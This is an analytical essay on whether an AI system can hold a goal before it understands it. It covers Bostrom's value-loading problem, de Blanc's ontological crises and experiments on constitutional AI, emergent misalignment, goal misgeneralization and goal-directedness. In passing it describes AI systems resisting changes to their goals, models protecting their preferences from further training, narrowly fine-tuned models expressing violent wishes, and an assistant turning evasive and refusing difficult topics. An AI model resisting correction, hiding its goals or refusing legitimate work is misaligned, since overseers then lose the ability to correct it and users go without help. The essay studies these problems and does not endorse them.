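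The maker's understanding doesn't show that the goal belongs to the maker alone. A sailor who finds her position with printed tables may have no idea how astronomers calculated them, but she is the one who wants to get home. She also understands a good deal about boats, while a machine with only a table has no comparable knowledge. But the reply already concedes that the machine can pursue the goal without understanding it, because the maker's knowledge would be irrelevant if the understanding had to be inside the machine.

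Where the understanding is located matters more when conditions change. If somebody moves the sailor's home port, she can look for the new one on a chart. The table machine will keep steering for the old port until its maker changes the entries.

### Failing at a goal and lacking one

On the day George Washington died in 1799, his doctors took several pints of blood from him. This almost certainly made him worse, but they were trying to help him recover. They had a bad model of the human body and acted sensibly according to it. They also tried gargles and blisters, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted to remove his blood.

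A system can also have a good world model but plan badly, as Richens and colleagues point out, and their method may then fail to detect that model. Or it may plan well with a good model and still fail because the goal is almost impossible. Their measure of success allows for this by comparing the agent with the best possible one. If no agent could reach a goal more than 1 per cent of the time, an agent that reaches it 0.9 per cent of the time has a δ of only 0.1.

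Washington's doctors would do very badly by this measure, because better treatment was possible. But Richens and colleagues also describe a variation that only requires the agent to do well according to its own world model, and the observer recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. An observer who applied this to the doctors would find that they believed bleeding cured people. This fits Stalnaker's account of desire, on which the doctors still had their goal even though they failed at it, because bleeding would have helped if their beliefs had been true.

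Weak systems may have too few beliefs for this to be much help. An alternative is to make the task easier and see whether the system gets closer to the goal. A bad chess player wins more often if she has longer to think or a weaker opponent. The doctors would presumably have stopped bleeding their patients if somebody had shown them that it was harmful. The rigid wasp does better when the experimenter stops interfering. But the original calculator would still only do sums if it had more time, an owner who was easier to please, or a complete psychology textbook stored alongside its sentence about happiness. Adding circuits that let it use the textbook would not count as making the task easier, because that would turn the calculator into a different machine.

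## Fixing a goal before the system can understand it

Suppose an engineer builds that different machine anyway, improving the calculator in stages until it can use the psychology textbook and much else. She has to choose when to give it the goal of maximising human happiness. Early on, it can't tell a happy person from a miserable one. By the time it can, it may be pursuing something else and be clever enough to stop her from changing its goal.

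Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raises this difficulty in its twelfth chapter, as part of what he calls the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, another post for the reading group on the book, summarises that problem as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. Bostrom thought it might be too late to give an AI those goals once it was clever enough to understand them, because an AI that already had different final goals would resist attempts to change them.

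### Too early or too late

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A system can hold a goal only if it already has the concepts that the goal needs.
2. While a system is weak, it lacks the concepts that "maximise human happiness" needs.
3. By the time it has those concepts, it also has other final goals.
4. A system with final goals has a reason to stop people from changing them.
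5. A system that is capable enough to have the concepts is also capable enough to act on that reason.

If all five are true, there is never a good time to give a system this goal. The first is false if a goal can refer to something the system will only learn about later, the way someone can promise to carry out a will before reading it.

The second premise seemed safer in 2014 than it does now. In his book, Bostrom mostly imagines programmers writing the goal as code before the AI exists, when the only good representations of happiness are in human brains. One reader argued that language models have changed this, because they can provide a detailed representation of happiness long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Other readers replied that Bostrom never expected a lack of understanding to be the main problem. In his book, a superintelligent AI may know that its programmers meant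 something else and still pursue what they wrote. These readers thought an early representation of happiness helps only if somebody can find it inside the machine and turn it into the machine's goal. The first reader agreed that careless training on a language model's judgements would give bad results, but thought the problem had gone from practically impossible to tricky.

The third premise is false for any system that learns a lot without pursuing much. A network that predicts text might learn what makes people happy and have no final goal, or only one about predicting text. The engineer could then add her goal without replacing an existing one.

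Bostrom defended the fourth premise by arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future. He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it in a bargain, or because others cared what its goals were. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, and a designer could try to use this by giving a machine the final goal of accepting corrections. It might also delete part of a goal that took a lot of storage and was unlikely to affect its choices. This last exception could matter for small machines, because a long encoding that a weak system can't yet use wastes storage unless the system expects to become clever enough to use it.

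The fifth premise is open to doubt, because a machine might go through a period in which it understood the goal but could not resist changes to its goals. A ten-year-old, for example, has a fairly good idea of what happiness is but can't stop her parents from sending her to a different school. One of Bostrom's readers, however, doubted that AIs would have a good enough concept of human values before they could prevent people from changing their goals. A concept that serves a ten-year-old well might fail badly if a powerful machine tried to maximise it. The length of the period depends on how good the concept has to be and how quickly the machine improves.

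### Writing the goal into a separate part

It is easiest to give a goal to the kind of machine Armstrong described, which has a separate function for scoring outcomes. An engineer can replace this reward function at any time without changing the world model or the planner, which seems to remove the timing problem.

However, the reward function has to read the world model. The AI researcher Alex Turner, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), gives the example of an AI that is supposed to value trees, with a reward function that looks up how many trees its world model contains. The designers can write this function before training only if they also write the world model by hand. If the AI learns its world model, nobody knows in advance which circuits will represent trees or how.

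Many learning systems have no separate reward function to replace once they are trained. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns directly which actions tend to earn reward, without predicting their consequences. Similarly, a woman who drives to the airport every day may no longer think about the route, but that habit won't help her get to the hospital. A program trained for only one reward may also ignore everything irrelevant to that reward, and nobody can recover this information from it later. Engineers accept these limits because planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computing power, so it would be a mistake to expect a fully interchangeable goal by default.

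This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, because an engineer might still build one rigid network for each goal. A critic of the expense argument added that language models are at least partly flexible, since they can pursue any goal that a person in their training text might plausibly have. Another pointed out that rigidity could be good or bad for safety. A system trained to chat might be easy to steer towards friendliness and hard to steer towards seeking power, while the reverse might be true of a system trained to win long games.

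The expense argument suggests a second reason why late changes might fail. Even a machine that doesn't resist a new goal might need a great deal of retraining, because its old goal affects everything it has learned to do.

### Training the goal in

With training, the engineer can reward the machine whenever the people around it are happy, without writing the goal down. But rewards can only teach the machine to act on distinctions it can make. If it can recognise smiles and nothing subtler, it will earn most of the reward by pursuing smiles.

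Suppose the system later learns that people sometimes smile when they are sad. If training continues, its mistakes will reduce its reward, and it may come to pursue happiness instead. Or it may already care about smiles for their own sake, and please the engineer only so that she won't change this goal. We can't tell from the argument alone which is more likely, so it is a question for experiments.

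An engineer might try to avoid the problem by training a new machine to pursue the concept of happiness represented in an older one. One of Bostrom's readers objected that nobody knows how to do this. Researchers can find activity in a network that correlates with some behaviour, but that is far from extracting an exact concept and using it as a training objective.

### Pointing to something the system will learn

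A solicitor can agree to follow the instructions in a sealed envelope without knowing what they are. The goal already affects what he does, since he keeps the envelope safe and would object if somebody swapped it. Similarly, designers could give an AI the goal of doing whatever certain people would want on reflection, and let it find out later what that is. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Its best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) warned that this may be very difficult to implement, and looked for less ideal goals that might be easier.

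*Superintelligence 14* raises the question of what an AI must have before it can work out how to carry out people's will. An obvious candidate is a lot of information about human values, but a machine that uses a pointer can collect much of this information later. At the start, it needs a way to recognise the people in question, some hypotheses about what they want, and rules for what counts as evidence. In the terms of *Superintelligence 21*, it needs a prior, which assigns an initial probability to each possible value function. It can then choose the action a with the highest value of

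Σ P(U | evidence) × U(a)

where U(a) is how good the action is according to the value function U, and the sum covers every value function that the machine considers possible.

Suppose a machine can play music or stay silent, and initially thinks it equally likely that its owner prefers either. It assumes that she would switch the music off with probability 0.8 if she preferred silence and 0.1 if she preferred music. She switches it off. The probability that she prefers silence is now

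0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

The machine could start without knowing what she liked, but it needed both hypotheses, the numbers 0.8 and 0.1, and a connection between its conclusion and its actions. If she wanted different music, it would never learn this, because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

"What these people would want on reflection" requires far more of the machine, which has to distinguish what people want now from what they would want if they thought about it. It also has to distinguish careful thought from manipulation, or it could meet the goal by talking everyone into wanting something easy to provide. An interpreter that could make these distinctions might be nearly as large as one for happiness itself. A simpler pointer, such as "whatever makes her press the key", requires much less of the machine but identifies the wrong thing.

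The first premise of the timing argument is probably false as stated, because a system can hold a goal that refers to happiness without yet knowing much about happiness. But the system still needs concepts of people, wanting and evidence, which a pocket calculator lacks.

### When the concepts change

A goal that works at the start may not keep its meaning. Suppose programmers give a machine that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the machine then switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. Such a change in a system's basic concepts is called an ontology shift. It can cause what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis, in which the agent can't make plans until it decides what its old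 goal means in the new model.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the machine's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build a machine usually care about its effects on the world, and a machine with a goal about its inputs may try to manipulate them. He suggested translating the goal from the old model to the new one. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ translates states of the new model into states of the old one, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The translation can be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds partly to each of several old ones. To find it, a computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about sensor readings and the effects of actions.

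He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best of ten searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's new goal was therefore to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

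A smaller example shows how the translation can go less smoothly. Suppose a machine believes its owner is always either happy (worth 1) or unhappy (worth 0). It expects her to smile 90 per cent of the time when she is happy and 10 per cent when she is unhappy. It then discovers that she has three possible states. She smiles 90 per cent of the time when she is contented, 10 per cent when she is miserable and 70 per cent when she is putting on a brave face.

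"Contented" translates as "happy" and "miserable" as "unhappy". Let a be the extent to which the brave face counts as happy. To get the right number of smiles, the machine needs

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.7

so a is 0.75. The values of the three states are then 1, 0.75 and 0.

Now suppose the machine also considers what happens when it leaves her alone. In the old model, she stays happy or unhappy. In the new one, she stays contented or miserable, but the brave face always turns to misery. On this evidence alone, the brave face is a form of unhappiness and a should be 0. De Blanc's method adds up the errors in both kinds of prediction, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The total is smallest when a is about 0.28.

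The value of a affects what the machine does. Given a choice between a guaranteed brave face and an even chance of contentment or misery, it will choose the brave face when a is 0.75 and the gamble when a is 0.28. Neither number depends on what the owner meant by "happy". De Blanc intended the translation to use only the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states. He also described his method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

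In this example, the machine's stored goal still gives 1 to "happy" and 0 to "unhappy". The machine has arguably kept its goal for contentment and misery, but the old goal doesn't specify a value for a brave face. Two machines could start with identical goals, translate them differently and make opposite choices.

A fixed goal can also appear to change when it has not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does useful work and has a delightful personality. Later it realises that putting implants in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal more reliably. If its idea of happiness always included the pleasure such implants produce, only its knowledge of how to produce happiness has changed. If the idea never covered brain implants, the AI has had to extend its goal to a new case, as with the brave face.

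The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more optimistic in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argued that if an early AI has a reasonable variety of human values and is clever enough to improve dramatically, it will understand what it means to retain those values and will want to do so. This was partly because people want advanced AIs to retain human values, so the AI would start with that wish among its own values. But wanting to retain a goal doesn't settle how to translate it, and a machine that wanted to keep its owner happy would still have to decide how much weight to give to happiness the owner was only pretending to feel.

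People seem to manage ontology shifts fairly well. They still love their dogs after learning that dogs consist of cells. A participant in the discussion of Turner's post suggested that people add new concepts without discarding the old ones, and hardly ever think of a friend as a pile of cells. Another observed that some people do have a crisis when physics makes them doubt free will. They then look for an idea that fits the cases they are still sure about. An AI might do the same if it kept its old concepts, but de Blanc's agent replaces its old model.

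### Whether goals get simpler

Some people expect a system's goals to become simpler as it grows more intelligent. They argue that more intelligent systems describe the world using a few general principles instead of many separate facts. If a system's goals are part of that description, they should become simpler too. The simplest goals might be something like making as many copies as possible of some tiny pattern. On this view, a machine could start with a rich idea of human happiness and end up with a much poorer goal.

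One critic replied that goals and beliefs are different kinds of thing, so a system that improves its beliefs should reinterpret its goal as faithfully as it can, and there is no reason for the goal to shrink. The argument's defender thought the two were less separate, since a person's goal of achieving something is often much like a deep belief that it would be good. The defender added that if goals and beliefs were unrelated in the agents that actually arise, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human to have goals about souls or phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released.

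Another critic argued that a dog is more intelligent than a single-celled paramecium and has more complex goals, and that the same is true of a human compared with a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao may have a more compressed understanding of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems that they couldn't understand. More intelligent minds can represent more things, so the total complexity of their goals may increase even if each goal takes fewer bits to represent.

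This seems right about goals in general, but it is only limited reassurance about one particular goal. A machine could acquire a hundred new goals and still simplify its idea of happiness by treating people who hide their unhappiness as content. Bostrom's exception about storage might give it a reason to do this, if the distinction rarely affected its choices. But the storage a goal needs matters less as a machine gets larger, so this reason should be strongest in weak systems.

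### Genes and learned concepts

A version of the timing problem arises with genes, which influence what a person will want before that person has learned anything. Turner argued that genes therefore can't directly specify goals about learned concepts. The part of the brain that models the world probably starts out largely random, so the concept of death won't form in a predictable place, and genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes the person afraid. The nerve cells carrying signals from the eye are in predictable places, so genes can build a circuit that detects simple features of a face.

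Turner considered three possibilities. Genes may have solved the problem of finding learned concepts in a way that AI designers could copy, they may have solved it in a way that designers can't copy, or they may be unable to directly address most of the interesting things that people think about. He favoured the last, partly because people born blind care about other people as much as anyone, even though their brains are organised differently and their concept of a person is therefore probably in an unusual place. He initially put the chance that genes use some complicated workaround at under 4 per cent. He later gave an 8 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, then lowered it to 3 per cent.

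Many readers thought this was too confident. One objection was that animals had elaborate systems for regulating hunger, reproduction and responses to danger long before they had large brains. Newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from these older systems, so a thought about an armed stranger can trigger an old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that the older systems can reach abstract concepts.

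Another reader cited imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows large moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents. Once it has learned to recognise them, it follows only them. If a human or a glider is there at the critical time, the chick may follow that instead. Turner replied that the chick's first detector responds to simple sensory features, which he had never claimed were out of reach. He is right, but imprinting still shows how, in normal surroundings, a crude signal can attach a goal to a concept an animal has yet to learn.

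A third objection was that genes could specify a concept by examples. They might encode the equivalent of ten compressed pictures of trees and connect some response to whichever brain cell later reacted to them most strongly. The reader who suggested this didn't think it literally happens, and doubted it would keep working for a superintelligence with very strange concepts. Turner thought schemes like this tend to sound plausible and then fail when tried.

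Perhaps people are born with a coarse model of the world that already includes other humans, and learning only adds detail. Goals defined in the coarse model would then survive automatically, because every detailed state would belong to exactly one coarse state. This would remove the uncertainty in de Blanc's translation but preserve the coarse model's mistakes. If a machine's original idea of happiness included brave faces, the machine would always value them as much as real happiness.

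Part of the dispute is about the word "directly", since a signal that reliably leads to a concern for one's family could count as specifying that concern or merely as encouraging it. Most people on both sides accept that genes supply fairly simple signals and that learning produces much of what people come to want. A commenter under *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, guessed that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The commenter also compared roughly 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion connections in the brain. If this is roughly right, people start with something more like a set of pointers than a complete list of goals.

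These pointers are not very reliable. Some people don't want children, and some don't care about others at all. This matters little for natural selection, which works as long as enough individuals reproduce. An engineer with one very powerful machine would need a better success rate.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that knowledge and values evolved together, rather than one before the other. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Later animals could also see a thorn bush, predict that it would hurt and walk round it. Their predictions and values developed for the same purpose, and their values directed their attention to what was relevant.

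Heylighen thinks that intelligence without such values would be overwhelmed by possibilities. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, far too many for any computer to examine. He argues that language models avoid a similar problem because they learn from human writing what people find relevant and acceptable, as well as what is true. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, and that a language model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh.

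This last claim is too strong, because human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a prompt can make a cruel continuation plausible. The chess example doesn't support the broader conclusion very well either. Chess programs use rules of thumb, such as the value of a queen, to avoid examining every sequence of moves, and those rules serve the single final goal of winning. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb work for particular kinds of problem but doubts that they carry over to others. His argument is more persuasive against building a complete, value-free intelligence and only then adding a goal.

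If values and knowledge can grow together, the engineer doesn't have to choose between setting the goal too early and setting it too late. She could give her machine a crude idea of happiness and improve that idea as the machine learned more. Natural selection corrected animals' tastes, because animals that consistently liked poisonous fruit died, whether or not they wanted to keep their tastes. The machine would need somebody to correct it, and would have to remain correctable until its idea of happiness was good enough.

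## What experiments on trained systems show

Developers already do something like this with language models. They first train a model to predict ordinary text, which teaches it a great deal about people, and then train it further to behave as they would like. Because these models come in many sizes, researchers can test whether small ones are harder to give a goal to. They usually measure size by the number of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

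An experiment might show that a model understands a goal, holds it, or achieves it. These are easy to confuse because a model can answer well about a goal that doesn't influence anything else it does.

### Asking a model to avoid bias

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested eight models from the AI company Anthropic, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Each model answered a question with no added instruction, then the same question with a request to avoid stereotypes, and then with both that request and a prompt to think about how to avoid them before answering.

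In one test, the models filled in missing pronouns in sentences covering 60 occupations, such as one about a nurse whose shift was ending. Without the request, a model's use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job, whatever the model's size. The request reduced this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. In the largest model, it fell to about zero when the model could reason before answering, mostly because the model chose "their". When the researchers instead told the model what percentage of female pronouns to use for each job, the correlation rose almost to 1.

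The calculator gave the same answers whether its memory contained "maximise" or "minimise", but this model's answers depend on which sentence it receives. The sentence therefore guides what the model does, at least within a single answer.

The other two tests are weaker evidence for a threshold at 22 billion parameters. One consists of questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The request reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43 per cent, and thinking first reduced it by about 84 per cent. But models below 22 billion parameters scored close to zero without any request, so the test couldn't show that they were unable to correct bias. Similarly, in a test about admitting students to a law class, models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white applicants almost identically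 without being asked.

Ganguli and colleagues thought larger models had become better both at following instructions and at learning concepts such as discrimination from their training text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tried to separate these abilities by varying how explicit the request was. The requests ranged from a vague one not to stereotype to an explicit instruction to answer with "they", which a model can follow without knowing what a stereotype is.

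In tests of models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters, requests began to help at 3.8 billion. Every model of at least that size performed perfectly with the explicit request. The vague request helped too, but the smaller models gained more from extra detail than the largest one did. Stating a goal more explicitly can apparently make up for a model's weaker ability to interpret it.

Size only partly explains the new threshold. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, did better on some tests than a Llama 2 model 18 times larger, and Liu and colleagues attributed much of this to its safety training. The two smallest models couldn't answer in the right format, so their failure is poor evidence about their grasp of social norms. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, also found differences between models of similar size. Four uncensored models with 7 to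 9 billion parameters criticised and revised their own harmful answers, which made the Llama-based models much less harmful but helped the others less.

None of this shows that a model holds the goal of being fair. When Liu and colleagues asked for biased answers, the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters became less fair on every test. A model that is fair or unfair on request has at most the goal of following instructions. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) is more sceptical, and argues that language models are not morally sensitive and can't use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves. These experiments therefore mostly test whether a model can understand a goal and follow an instruction, and provide little evidence of what it would do if nobody asked.

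### Training on one broad principle

The experiment most like typing "maximise human happiness" into a machine used the principle "do what's best for humanity", which is only three characters longer. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers according to written principles and another model learns from its judgements. In practice they wrote nine versions of the principle, such as asking which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The procedure went roughly like this:

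1. A language model wrote 97,706 questions designed to reveal troubling tendencies, such as a desire for power.
2. A model with 6.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each question.
3. A model with 175 billion parameters read one version of the principle and judged which answer was better.
4. The researchers trained preference models, which give each answer a score, to agree with these judgements. The preference models had between 6.4 billion and 175 billion parameters.
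5. They trained an assistant with 175 billion parameters to give answers that the largest preference model scored highly.

A preference model is an interpreter, because it turns a goal into judgements about answers. Kundu and colleagues tested theirs on nine sets of questions in which one answer expressed a worrying wish, such as a desire to survive or to gain power. Average performance rose sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the broad principle seemed to work only at the larger size. The smaller preference models were fairly good at detecting ordinary harmful answers.

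The smaller preference models did not have to work out what the principle meant. The model with 175 billion parameters did that, and they only had to learn from its judgements. Even with nearly 100,000 comparisons, they could not recognise the worrying wishes. This failure does not show that a model with 52 billion parameters is too small to understand what is best for humanity.

The jump also depended on the training data. In a related experiment with narrower principles, preference models improved sharply with size when a 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. When a 175-billion-parameter model wrote them, preference models of every size did only moderately well, so there was no such jump. The researchers suggested that the smaller model's answers were better training data because they were more varied. The results therefore don't show that the goal requires a model with 175 billion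 parameters.

The trained assistant is better evidence about whether a system can hold a goal. It expressed much less desire for power or survival than an assistant with standard constitutional training. People who compared the two in conversation found it nearly as harmless as the standard one, if its training also included examples of helpfulness. Without those examples, it became evasive after about 250 training steps and started referring people to human experts. Refusing to discuss anything difficult is an easy way to avoid saying anything that sounds dangerous, but it isn't what is best for humanity.

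Kundu and colleagues measured what the assistant said and did not claim that it had desires. They noted that a more capable system might state some goals and hide others. They also trained only large assistants on the broad principle, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a small, weak assistant could hold the goal if a large preference model interpreted it and supervised the training.

The researchers tried a broad principle because anyone who writes a separate rule for each bad tendency has to think of all the tendencies in advance, and they doubted that long lists of rules would work well for more sophisticated models. The disadvantage is that the AI has to interpret the principle, and its interpretation will depend on the text it learned from and will probably vary with language, culture and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to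 detect before the system is in use. More specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular harms.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues, more radically, that such training teaches a model which answers count as complying with a principle, not what the principle means. This objection is persuasive if the model's judgements fail as soon as the cases change. But a model that could reliably judge outcomes and predict how to reach them in new cases would understand the principle. There is some evidence that models can judge outcomes in new cases. The largest good-for-humanity preference model detected conventional harmful answers better than one trained on people's own judgements of harm, despite having no training for that task. It was much less reliable about an AI's claims to an identity of its own, choosing the intended answer only about 60 per cent of the time.

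### Values from the beginning of training

More recent experiments have had some success with much smaller models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put values into a model's training text from the beginning, when its parameters were still random and it understood nothing. They added first-person comments to about 10 per cent of the documents, each reacting to the preceding text in the light of a written constitution. A model with 35 billion parameters wrote the comments, which averaged 53 tokens (words or parts of words).

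Other models received the same comments only in the final stage of this first phase, or not at all. All the models then had the same further training as assistants. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

The larger models trained with the comments from the start followed the constitution better than those that got them late. They also made safer choices in dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. Across such dilemmas, the models with early comments prioritised truthfulness and justice most, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Models with early comments avoided risky choices more often than those with late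 comments, by about 4 percentage points among the smaller models and 19 among the larger ones.

This counts against the idea that it is useless to start instilling values before a system can understand them. But the method is less like fixing a goal in advance than it sounds, because the comments continued throughout training. The model could learn what truthfulness was and why it mattered from the same documents. A much larger model had also applied the constitution to each document.

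The larger models also had five times as much text, so the growing advantage does not by itself show that larger models are better at acquiring values. Late comments were at least as good as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful.

The benefits shrank when the later training didn't match the character in the comments. Minder and colleagues think this training has to connect the assistant to a character the model can already imitate. This resembles the difference between storing a goal and holding one, because a model might be able to write as an honest character without answering users honestly. But the dilemmas measured only which of two written options the model assigned a higher probability, which is not direct evidence of how it would act.

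Experimenters have also found that some capable models behave in ways that help protect their existing preferences from further training, which is a reason to give a system its goal early.

Greater ability doesn't seem to bring human priorities automatically. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) compared the priorities that 75 models expressed with those of people and found that larger, newer and more capable models did not reliably match people better. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that values and intelligence can vary separately, but it is weak support. The models' developers were mostly trying to produce similar, agreeable assistants, and the study compared the priorities the models expressed, not what they did.

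### Broad dispositions from narrow training

Training can also produce values that nobody intended. In 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on code with security holes, and it began to express violent and power-hungry wishes on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. If narrow training had the same effect on very small models, that would suggest a weak system can easily acquire something as broad as a wish to harm people.

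In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both copies to complete 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

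Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for the best behaviour. The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one in each of two runs.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
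| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, did not show the effect. Overall, the correlation between a model's size and the damage was 0.67. It was 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein used medical training data instead of code.

So this broad disposition is harder to produce in small models, at least with insecure code. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters and only one was affected in both runs. Models that initially behaved better also deteriorated more, even after allowing for size. The type of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which medical data produced misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time in a 32-billion-parameter model and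 between 0 and 9 per cent of the time in a related 8-billion-parameter model.

It is doubtful whether a disposition like this is a goal. A bad-tempered man may insult many people without trying to achieve anything. On Stalnaker's account, a desire must be for a particular result. The model's sentence completions can't reveal whether it has such a desire. A researcher would have to put it in situations where harming people requires different actions, and see whether it switches to whichever action works.

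The timing also suggests that the disposition isn't simply part of learning the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that the misalignment came from training the model after it had learned the task, and that stopping early would usually prevent it.

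Even if the disposition is a goal, adding it may require only a small change to the model. A large model has learned from many stories about villains, so the extra training may only have to select a character it can already imitate. In other experiments that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, adding a single fixed pattern to a network's internal activity produced broad misalignment. This fits Taylor's point that a goal needs little extra code in a mind that already has the right concepts. These findings don't help a designer who wants to put a complex goal into a system without those concepts.

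### The wrong goal in a capable system

A system can also fail to acquire a goal that is well within its capacity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

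Getting the coin is a simple goal, and the reward specified it exactly. The program also had the capacity to learn it, since putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the program much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In the original training, running to the end had always earned the same reward as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

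The experiment shows that the program didn't hold the intended goal, but it doesn't show whether the program understood that goal. In training, the program had only ever found coins at the end of a level, so it never needed to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end, and it may have had no concept of a coin at all.

A game with keys and chests is better evidence that understanding isn't enough. The program earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The program often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could not use most of the extra keys. It evidently knew how to open a chest, but it had started to pursue keys as a final goal instead of as a means of opening chests.

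### Using less than full ability

Language models can usually work out what someone wants them to do, but they don't always use the skill they have. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave eight models tasks with imaginary blocks. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically around a tenth of the block's height, so doing the task carefully meant measuring each block several times.

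The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task. From that accuracy, they calculated how tall a tower the model would build if it applied its full skill. A model scores 0 if it does no better than random choice and 1 if it does as well as its own skill allows.

For example, suppose there are four blocks with heights anywhere between 5 and 10 centimetres. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2, its score is

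(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67

The score measures how fully a builder uses her ability, so a clumsy builder who does her best scores 1, while an expert who doesn't try as hard as she could scores less. This makes the score better than the tower's size at distinguishing having a goal from achieving it.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at moving blocks into a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when this was the last step of a longer task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below its full ability.

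Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The researchers ran these tests in the spring of 2025, and later models may do better. Lack of understanding was not the main cause of failure. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach a task, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best.

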